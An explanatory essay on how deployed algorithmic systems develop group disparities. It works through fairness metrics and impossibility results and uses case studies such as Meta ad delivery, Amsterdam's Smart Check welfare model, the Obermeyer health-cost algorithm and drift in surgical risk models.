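# Emergent properties of deployed AI systems: how they produce disparities and dehumanising outcomes, and how organisations can monitor for them

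## What an emergent property of a deployed AI system is

In *Algorithmic bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) examined a field test of an online ad for careers in science and engineering. The ad was meant to reach men and women alike, but fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers prize young women as an audience, so showing ads to them costs more, and an algorithm built to get the most views for the money showed this ad more often to men.

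An *emergent property* of a deployed AI system is a property of the whole system in use that tests of its parts before release did not show. The skew in the ad's delivery is an example. The delivery code calculated costs and had no rule about women, and the ad's wording was neutral. The skew arose when both were put into a market where other advertisers were bidding for the same young women.

A "deployed" system is one in use on real people. The "system" includes more than the model, which is the trained program that turns inputs into scores, rankings or text. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also includes the data pipelines, the user interfaces, the people who review and buy the technology, the incentives they work under and the habits of their organisation. Emergent properties may be harmless, but the harmful ones include *disparities*, which are measured differences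 between groups in how a system treats them or what happens to them, and *dehumanisation*, which means treating or perceiving people as less than fully human.

### Three kinds of bias

The idea that a computer system can become unfair through use is thirty years old. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sorted biases by their origin. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still places their scheme at the start of the academic field.

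*Preexisting bias* comes from social institutions and practices. One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples is a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981. The Act counted a man as the father of only his legitimate children but a woman as the mother of all her children, and the program reproduced this distinction.

*Technical bias* comes from technical constraints. An airline reservation system could fit only a few flights on one screen, and travel agents mostly booked from the first screen. A carrier therefore lost business when a ranking rule pushed its flights onto later screens.

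*Emergent bias* arises when a system is in use, after its design is complete. For example, the program that matched American medical graduates to hospitals was designed when few married couples applied together. As more women entered medicine, more couples applied, and they fared badly because the algorithm placed one partner first and fitted the other around that placement.

Friedman and Nissenbaum traced emergent bias to two sources. One is new knowledge in society that the system cannot take in, such as discoveries about treatment in the case of a medical expert system they imagined for AIDS patients. The other is a mismatch between the users and the design. A cash machine that relies on written instructions serves people badly in a neighbourhood where many cannot read. A mathematics game that rewards competition puts pupils at a disadvantage if their culture prizes cooperation. They wrote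 of "users", which suited the systems of 1996. Most people flagged by a fraud model today have never used the software, but the same kind of mismatch affects them.

Some later writers use the term more broadly. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites the three kinds and then concludes that bias in general is best understood as an emergent property of human-machine systems. But the term is more useful when it covers only cases where testing and fixing the model before launch would not have been enough. If someone could have found a skew by running the model on old records before launch, the sensible remedy is to find and fix it then.

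### Why a sound part can belong to an unsafe whole

Engineers who study accidents reached a similar view. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes a book by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT: "Safety is a system property, not a component property." In *Safety-III*, Leveson gives the example of a gun. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe. The gun is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it there is unsafe. The difference lies in the surroundings, so inspecting the gun more closely would not reveal it.

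Engineers normally study a complicated system by taking it apart, examining the pieces and adding up the results. According to Leveson, this method assumes that separating the parts does not distort the property of interest, and that the interactions among the parts are simple and fully known. In a hospital, the laboratory may analyse every specimen correctly and the physician may read every report correctly, but a patient can still come to harm if the record system garbles a report on its way from the laboratory to the physician.

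Kroll and colleagues describe a more serious case. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker, and offered that as sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, and nobody told the pilots. Two fatal crashes followed. According to Kroll and colleagues, AI developers make the same inference whenever they offer a model's benchmark scores for "fairness" or "safety" as evidence about the service that will contain the model. They regard such tests as necessary, but as tests of only one component of the service.

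*AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a property of the model, since some safety measures make most sense inside the model and others at the level of the system or its context. That seems right as a guide to where to intervene, but it does not justify inferring that a system is good because a component is good.

These ideas about accidents need one adjustment to apply to unfairness, because a disparity is harder to notice than a plane crash. It is a pattern across thousands of decisions, each of which may look reasonable to the person who handles it, and it comes to light only when somebody counts the outcomes by group.

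### Another use of the word

Readers of AI news will have seen "emergent" used in a different sense. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Multi-step reasoning is a standard example.

Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that the choice of metric produces them. Suppose a test gives credit only when all ten tokens (word fragments) of an answer are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets 60% of tokens right will pass about 0.6% of the time, and one that gets 95% right will pass about 60% of the time, so steady improvement in token accuracy looks like a sudden jump in test scores.

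Either way, Wei and colleagues compare a small model with a large one, which an evaluator can do in a laboratory without real users. The sense that matters for deployed systems compares a model on its own with the same model in use. This is closer to the older meaning in the study of complex systems, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defends. In that meaning, a system reorganises so that a new and often shorter description captures its behaviour, and the microscopic details are no longer needed to predict it. For example, "Young women cost more to reach, so fewer of them see the ad" describes how an ad system behaves without referring to its code.

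### Unpredicted or unpredictable

The definition of an emergent property requires only that the tests people ran did not show it, so a property can be emergent even if someone could have foreseen it.

Safety researchers have argued over the difference for decades. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have accidents that no one can foresee or prevent. The parts of these systems interact in unplanned ways, and a change in one part spreads to the others before operators understand it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They grant that engineers usually cannot predict every scenario, but argue that hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing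 every cause of sinking.

Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that before Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew the hazards and organisations failed to act. This argument should be treated with some caution, because warnings are easier to pick out after the event. In the shuttle programme, somebody had, in a sense, flagged nearly everything. Dulac and colleagues note that the programme had over 3,000 waivers in place at any time, each permitting flight with a potential problem not fully resolved.

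That excuse is weaker for disparities in AI systems, because the missing test is often easy to run. Anyone with access to the delivery records could have counted how many men and women saw the science ad. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view on 18 February 2025. It found that Facebook's algorithm showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). That October, the French rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination, a finding Meta rejected (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*). Other systems need a trial on live cases. The pilot of Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, revealed a skew that earlier tests had missed.

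Birhane reports that critics of the term "algorithmic bias" say it makes harms look like accidental side effects and so removes responsibility for them. The term "emergent" can be misused in the same way. A company that calls a disparity emergent has described where it arose, but has not shown that nobody could have looked for it.

### Measuring a disparity

Checking for a disparity requires choosing one of several measures. For example, a system might flag people for investigation in two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the property the system is meant to detect, is 10% in A and 20% in B. In both groups, the system finds 60% of the true cases, and 40% of its flags are wrong.

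| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 60 | 120 |
| People flagged wrongly | 40 | 80 |
| Miss rate (missed cases ÷ true cases) | 40% | 40% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people who should not be flagged) | 4.4% | 10% |
| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ whole group) | 4% | 8% |
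| Selection rate (all flags ÷ whole group) | 10% | 20% |

The vendor of this system can truthfully cite the miss rate and the false discovery rate to show that it is equally accurate for both groups, but the system is still more than twice as likely to flag an innocent person in B as one in A.

The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate, though it seems cruder. It requires only the results of the investigations and the size of the group. To calculate the rate, an organisation must also know how many unflagged people were innocent, and it rarely investigates them.

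### Why the measures conflict

No cleverer model would remove the disagreement in the table while remaining imperfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a few lines of algebra. Write p for the base rate, FNR for the miss rate (or false negative rate) and PPV for the share of flags that are right, which is one minus the false discovery rate. A group of N people contains pN true cases, and the system flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiply, divide by the (1 − p)N people who should not be flagged, and the false positive rate comes out as:

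FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 1/9 for A and 1/4 for B, which gives false positive rates of 4.4% and 10%. If the base rates differ while PPV and the miss rate stay equal, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system flags nobody wrongly or finds no true cases. Lowering B's false positive rate to 4.4% while keeping 40% of its flags wrong would mean finding only about 27% of B's true cases, compared with 60% of A's.

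Chouldechova's real case was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova found that both claims were true of the same Florida records. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Under the formula, that difference alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The recorded rates may themselves be misleading, because they depend partly on whom the police arrest.

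Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a companion result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% turn out to be true cases.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score, x, in both groups.
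- Balance for the negative class: everyone else has the same average score, y, in both groups.

Calibration makes the average score in a group equal its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy that equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues add that even satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, and that the result applies to human judges as much as to software.

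In the formula, p describes the population, not the model, so a disparity can emerge in deployment even if the model is unchanged and was tested properly. Suppose a developer tests a system on a sample where groups A and B both have a base rate of 10%. In each group, the system finds 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 4.4% of everyone else, so every measure is equal across the groups. If the system is then deployed where B's base rate is 20% and A's is still 10%, with those two rates unchanged, 40% of flags are still wrong in A, but only about 23% are wrong in B.

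None of this determines which measure to equalise. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, and the choice depends on how the flag is used. The false positive rate matters most when flagged people are penalised, and the miss rate when they are given help.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment practice has long used a simpler measure, the *impact ratio*, which doesn't require knowing who deserved to be selected. It is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants has an impact ratio of 0.7 for women. Under the four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 prompts scrutiny.

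The ratio needs care outside hiring, where being selected can be a disadvantage. In the fraud example, A's selection rate divided by B's is 0.5, far below the threshold, but B is the disadvantaged group because its members are selected more often. If not being selected is counted as the favourable outcome, the rates become 90% for A and 80% for B, and the ratio is 0.89, which passes. Group size also matters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. If an employer selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference is only two people. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 41% pass at 0.82, even though chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 9,000 people.

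The rule's legal standing is also in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims over unequal effects. The National Law Review also reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission separately plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, though the Commission says other agencies could keep applying them. In *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, the law firm Reed Smith expects some employers to be tempted to cut back their four-fifths calculations, and warns that legal risk remains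 even with less federal scrutiny.

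## When the people it meets differ from the people it was tested on

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to pick out applications that contain errors. The model finds 60% of the applications with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants and a base rate of 20%, so every measure is the same for both groups. The office then translates its form into the language most of group B speaks, without changing the model, and B's base rate falls to 10%.

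| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases flagged (60%) | 120 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 900 |
| People flagged wrongly (10%) | 80 | 90 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 8% | 9% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 15% |

The model now has fewer true cases to find in group B and more blameless people to flag by mistake. Since the translation, group B's false discovery rate has risen from 40% (80 of 200 flags were wrong) to 60% (90 of 150), while group A's is still 40%. Flags against group B are now less reliable, even though its applications have improved.

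An office that tracks only the false positive rate would see no change. Tracking selection rates as well would show that B's is now 0.75 times A's, which is below the four-fifths threshold, although here the difference favours B.

### Which fairness criteria survive

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved which fairness criteria still hold under this kind of change. They assume that within each group, only the proportion of true cases changes, and that both the true cases and everyone else look to the model as they did before.

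Under that assumption, the model gives true cases the same spread of scores as before, so its miss rate does not change, and neither does its false positive rate. A model that met *equalised odds* before the shift, meaning that its miss rates and false positive rates were equal across groups, will therefore still meet it afterwards.

Equal selection rates (*demographic parity*) can fail. With p again for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the share of true cases flagged:

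selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When the base rate p changes, the selection rate changes by that amount multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example this multiplier is 0.5, so a ten-point fall in the base rate lowers the selection rate by five points. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model better than guesswork cannot keep the two groups' selection rates equal under two different sets of base rates unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly.

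Equal false discovery rates (*predictive parity*) can also fail when the base rate changes. The false discovery rate varies nonlinearly with the base rate, so a small change in the base rate sometimes has a large effect. The share of all people who are false positives equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. At a fixed FPR, this share barely changes if true cases are rare both before and after, but it nearly doubles if the base rate falls from 50% to 7%.

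Because the error rates carry over, an organisation can estimate the new base rates from unlabelled cases and reset each group's threshold. When Asiaee and Aryan tried this on American income data, the gap in selection rates fell from 18.9 percentage points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The method only works if the organisation knows each person's group. Equalising selection rates can also widen the gap in error rates, which rose from about 3 points to about 15 in a test on synthetic data.

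They built their test populations so that the assumption held. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations change this way. The assumption is most plausible when exposure changes, for example when a disease spreads in one group but its symptoms stay the same.

Equalised odds offers no protection when the relationship between the recorded facts and the outcome changes. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts income. The model is at first almost perfectly accurate for women under 36 in private-sector jobs, who make up about a tenth of the data. Then the pay gap between the sexes shrinks and these women earn more, but the model's predictions for them do not change. Its accuracy for them drops sharply, while overall accuracy barely moves, because a 30-point fall for a tenth of the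 population would lower the total by only three points.

### Ten years of surgical records

Hospital data suggest that real changes are often of this messier kind. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained three models on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. The design followed a risk calculator that American surgeons use when advising patients, and race was not an input. The researchers then ran the models on each quarter's records from 2014 to 2023 and compared the results by race and sex. Because the study used stored records, it measured how well the models predicted outcomes, not how their predictions affected patients.

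*Fairness drift* is a change over time in the gap between groups. The study found it in all three models, where overall accuracy declined and the accuracy gap between women and men widened. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for black patients than for white patients. The readmission model's racial gaps stayed stable even though its overall accuracy fell.

Base rates changed in these years. Readmissions, for example, fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. But these changes cannot be the whole explanation, because the false positive rates rose too, and under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption they would have stayed the same. Something about the patients, their care or how hospitals recorded it must also have changed.

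Davis and colleagues found that updating the models had an inconsistent effect on the gaps in both accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual rates). They kept a second copy of each model and adjusted it whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes among patients as a whole. This meant updating the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

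| Gap | Model left alone | Model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable difference |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, black and white patients | Widened | Still widened, though both groups gained |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, and wider in later years than if left alone |
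| Readmission: calibration, women and men | No clear trend reported | Wider in later years than if left alone, but possibly by chance |

Men accounted for 91% of the cases, which probably explains the last two rows. Fitting the update to all patients meant fitting it mostly to men, and it improved predictions more for men than for women.

I would be wrong to count those rows simply as harm, however.

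Without updates, the pneumonia model's gap between men and women narrowed because its predictions for men got worse, which did not benefit women. Comparing the updated and non-updated versions by this gap alone would have favoured the non-updated one, even though it had got worse.

The individual rows deserve limited confidence because the samples of women were small and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran. They also had too few patients of other races to include them. The finding that updates had no consistent effect on fairness is more reliable because it rests on the pattern across all the rows.

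### A fixed value in a moving market

Drift can also reduce a disparity. In Cook County, Illinois, an assessor sets a value for each home, which determines the owner's property tax and normally stays in force for three years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared those values with sale prices. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessment about 27% lower relative to its price, so owners of cheap homes were overtaxed. Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. By the end of the three-year cycle, the gap had shrunk from about 27% to about 23%, although the assessor had not changed any values.

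The county meanwhile replaced its old valuation method with a machine-learning model, introduced in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In Chicago, the model removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheap homes, though the strength of the statistical evidence depends on the estimation method. In the northern suburbs it changed little, because the old values were already fairly accurate.

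The model brought no detectable gain in the south either. Market changes had already corrected part of the problem there, and in 2023 prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, which left the new values too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model undervalued them. An auditor would have credited the model with a large improvement after looking only at Chicago, but with none after looking only at the south.

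### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few public bodies have let outsiders see how their models performed on live cases. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that evidence on deployed public-sector systems remains limited. Amsterdam is an exception. The city ran journalists' tests on its own records for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and gave them the totals by group.

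Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which caseworkers decide which to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. The model scored each application, and any that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

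The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The model had therefore learned from people whom somebody already suspected.

To judge fairness, the city chose the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly, and they argued that the false discovery rate says more about efficiency than about the effect on vulnerable groups. The choice mattered, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show:

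| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Only the false discovery rate makes the model look harder on Dutch applicants.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women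 and Dutch nationals.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, changing how much each past case counts when the model is fitted. Among "investigation worthy" cases, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being labelled "investigation worthy", which also reduced the influence of any feature correlated with nationality.

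The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, the gap between men and women remained, and parents fared worse relative to non-parents than before. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women, unprotected.

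The live pilot took place in mid-2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry). The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

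The model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on its chosen metrics and ended because of political concerns. Lighthouse's account is more detailed and is based on the pilot's results.

Staff wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured.

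### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established the cause. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the excess flags. If the scores were accurate for a pool in which half the people were true cases, but only 7% of live applicants were true cases, a live applicant who scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being one. A higher threshold would have reduced the flags, but whether it would have removed the new bias is much less clear.

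A shift in the population is the obvious possible explanation, and the table above allows a rough check. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of people who should not be flagged. The rest are true cases, which by this calculation made up about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the test data. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares on data with that mix, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants.

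If both base rates fell to the same low level and Asiaee and Aryan's assumption holds, the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones, the opposite of what happened. Base rates alone could have reversed the gap only if true cases had remained far more common among non-Dutch applicants, for example at roughly 30% compared with 7% among Dutch applicants. A simple fall in base rates is therefore a poor explanation, though the applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

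Chance is harder to dismiss. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference then means it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability drops to about 4%. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the full swing from disadvantaging men to disadvantaging women, although the earlier estimate also had a margin of error.

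The labels may also have been inconsistent. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the application did not merit investigation, and the city admitted that such judgements were open to interpretation. If investigators applied a different standard in the pilot, when their decisions had consequences, the measured bias could have changed even if the model was flagging the same kinds of people. Having several investigators independently judge the same files, without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality, would test this directly. Twelve more months of live cases would have made it much clearer whether the reversal was luck, but not whether the labels were consistent, because the same investigators would still have supplied them.

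## When the system pursues a stand-in for the real goal

A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what its owner cares about. For example, Amsterdam's Smart Check learned to predict which applications investigators would call "investigation worthy", but the city wanted to find applications with something wrong in them.

Most systems need a stand-in, or proxy, for the real goal because databases don't record who needs help or who would be good at a job. This causes problems when the same value of the proxy means different things in different groups. A model can then predict the proxy accurately for everybody and still put one group at a disadvantage, even if the population never changes.

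### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

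The product calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

The score was a forecast of the patient's medical costs, and Black and white patients with similar scores did have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

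At the same cost, the hospital's Black patients were sicker than its white patients because they received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that other barriers may explain the gap, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Spending on Black patients was also lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

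A more accurate cost forecast would not remove the disparity. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients. A white patient with six conditions and a Black patient with eight would each cost $12,000, so a perfect cost model would give them the same score even though the Black patient has more conditions.

### What a different target would change

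The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the white patient was healthier, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. It does not measure the effect of a better target, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it that way.

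No hospital could have used that procedure, because it relied on each patient's actual health in the year being predicted. It also never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one, so all the places it freed went to Black patients.

Changing the target has a smaller, though still large, effect. The researchers trained three new models the same way, again without race, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows what the top 3% of each model's scores captured among patients held back for testing.

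| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would have seen fairly modest differences, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

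The middle row matters most to a hospital that cares mainly about money. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. These programmes are good at preventing such crises, but they tend to increase spending on primary care and home help. Total cost was therefore a doubtful target even for saving money. Predicting avoidable costs instead would have raised the Black share by half.

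Doctors made the final decision on many of these patients, but their review corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

### Whether a test could have caught it

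The industry's tests did not reveal this disparity. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The check required stored records rather than live use, so a developer with such records could have run it before release.

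The case therefore technically meets the definition of an emergent property, since the tests people ran did not show the skew, but it is a poor example of a problem that can be found only through use. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, it is mostly preexisting bias, because unequal access to care entered the model through the choice of what to predict.

The unfairness began when hospitals used a forecast of cost as a measure of need. A finance department could have used the same scores to plan next year's budget without treating any patient unfairly.

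The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Using the same input data and training process, it cut the excess by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product. The original product would have passed an audit that took its objective as given. Ragnedda and Ruiu's wider argument from the case is unaffected by their error over the 46.5% figure. They argue that an audit should establish who chose a system's objective, name the proxies and explain why each one represents the underlying goal.

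### How an ad finds its audience

Online advertising also runs on a proxy, but there a check of stored records would not be enough. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as visits to a website. Whenever Meta has a chance to show an ad to someone in that audience, all the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

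total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. A landlord may want every eligible renter to hear about a flat, but the auction favours the renters who seem most likely to click. Meta's software usually also sets the bids and spends the budget for the advertiser.

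Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the quality score has no effect. The software predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, so the ad is worth 2 cents in auctions for men's attention and 1.5 cents in auctions for women's. If the best rival ad is always worth 1.8 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men's attention and none for women's, so a modest difference in predicted clicks means that only men see the job. In practice, the value of rival ads varies, so the skew is smaller.

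Now suppose the software predicts that men and women are equally likely to click, at 2%, but rivals' ads are worth 1.8 cents when shown to men and 2.2 cents when shown to women. Again, only men see the job ad. Lambrecht and Tucker explained the skew in their science-careers ad this way.

No one asked for an audience of men in either case. Meta (2023) has acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads are distributed to different groups even without demographic targeting. A developer might find some skews in the click predictions beforehand by checking ads one at a time. But a skew that comes from rival bids exists only in the live market and can change from day to day. Ad delivery is therefore a much better example of an emergent disparity than the health-care algorithm.

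### The paired-ad experiments

An advertiser who finds that mostly men saw a job ad cannot tell whether the cause was the platform's predictions, rival bids or who was online. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to control for the last two, by running pairs of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. High prices for women's attention should affect both ads equally, so a difference in who sees them points to how the platform treats their content. They found that delivery was skewed by gender and by race.

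*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the method to college ads. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. If delivery software learns from who responded to for-profit colleges in the past, it may steer those colleges' ads towards Black users.

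The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and none was very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. The ads had the same headline and showed a campus or a logo, but no faces.

Meta tells advertisers what region an ad's viewers are in, but not their race. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and built audiences in which all the Black members lived in one set of regions and all the white members in another. If the Black members came from around Raleigh, the researchers could infer that a viewer in Raleigh was Black. They then repeated each test with the regions swapped, so that geography could not explain the result.

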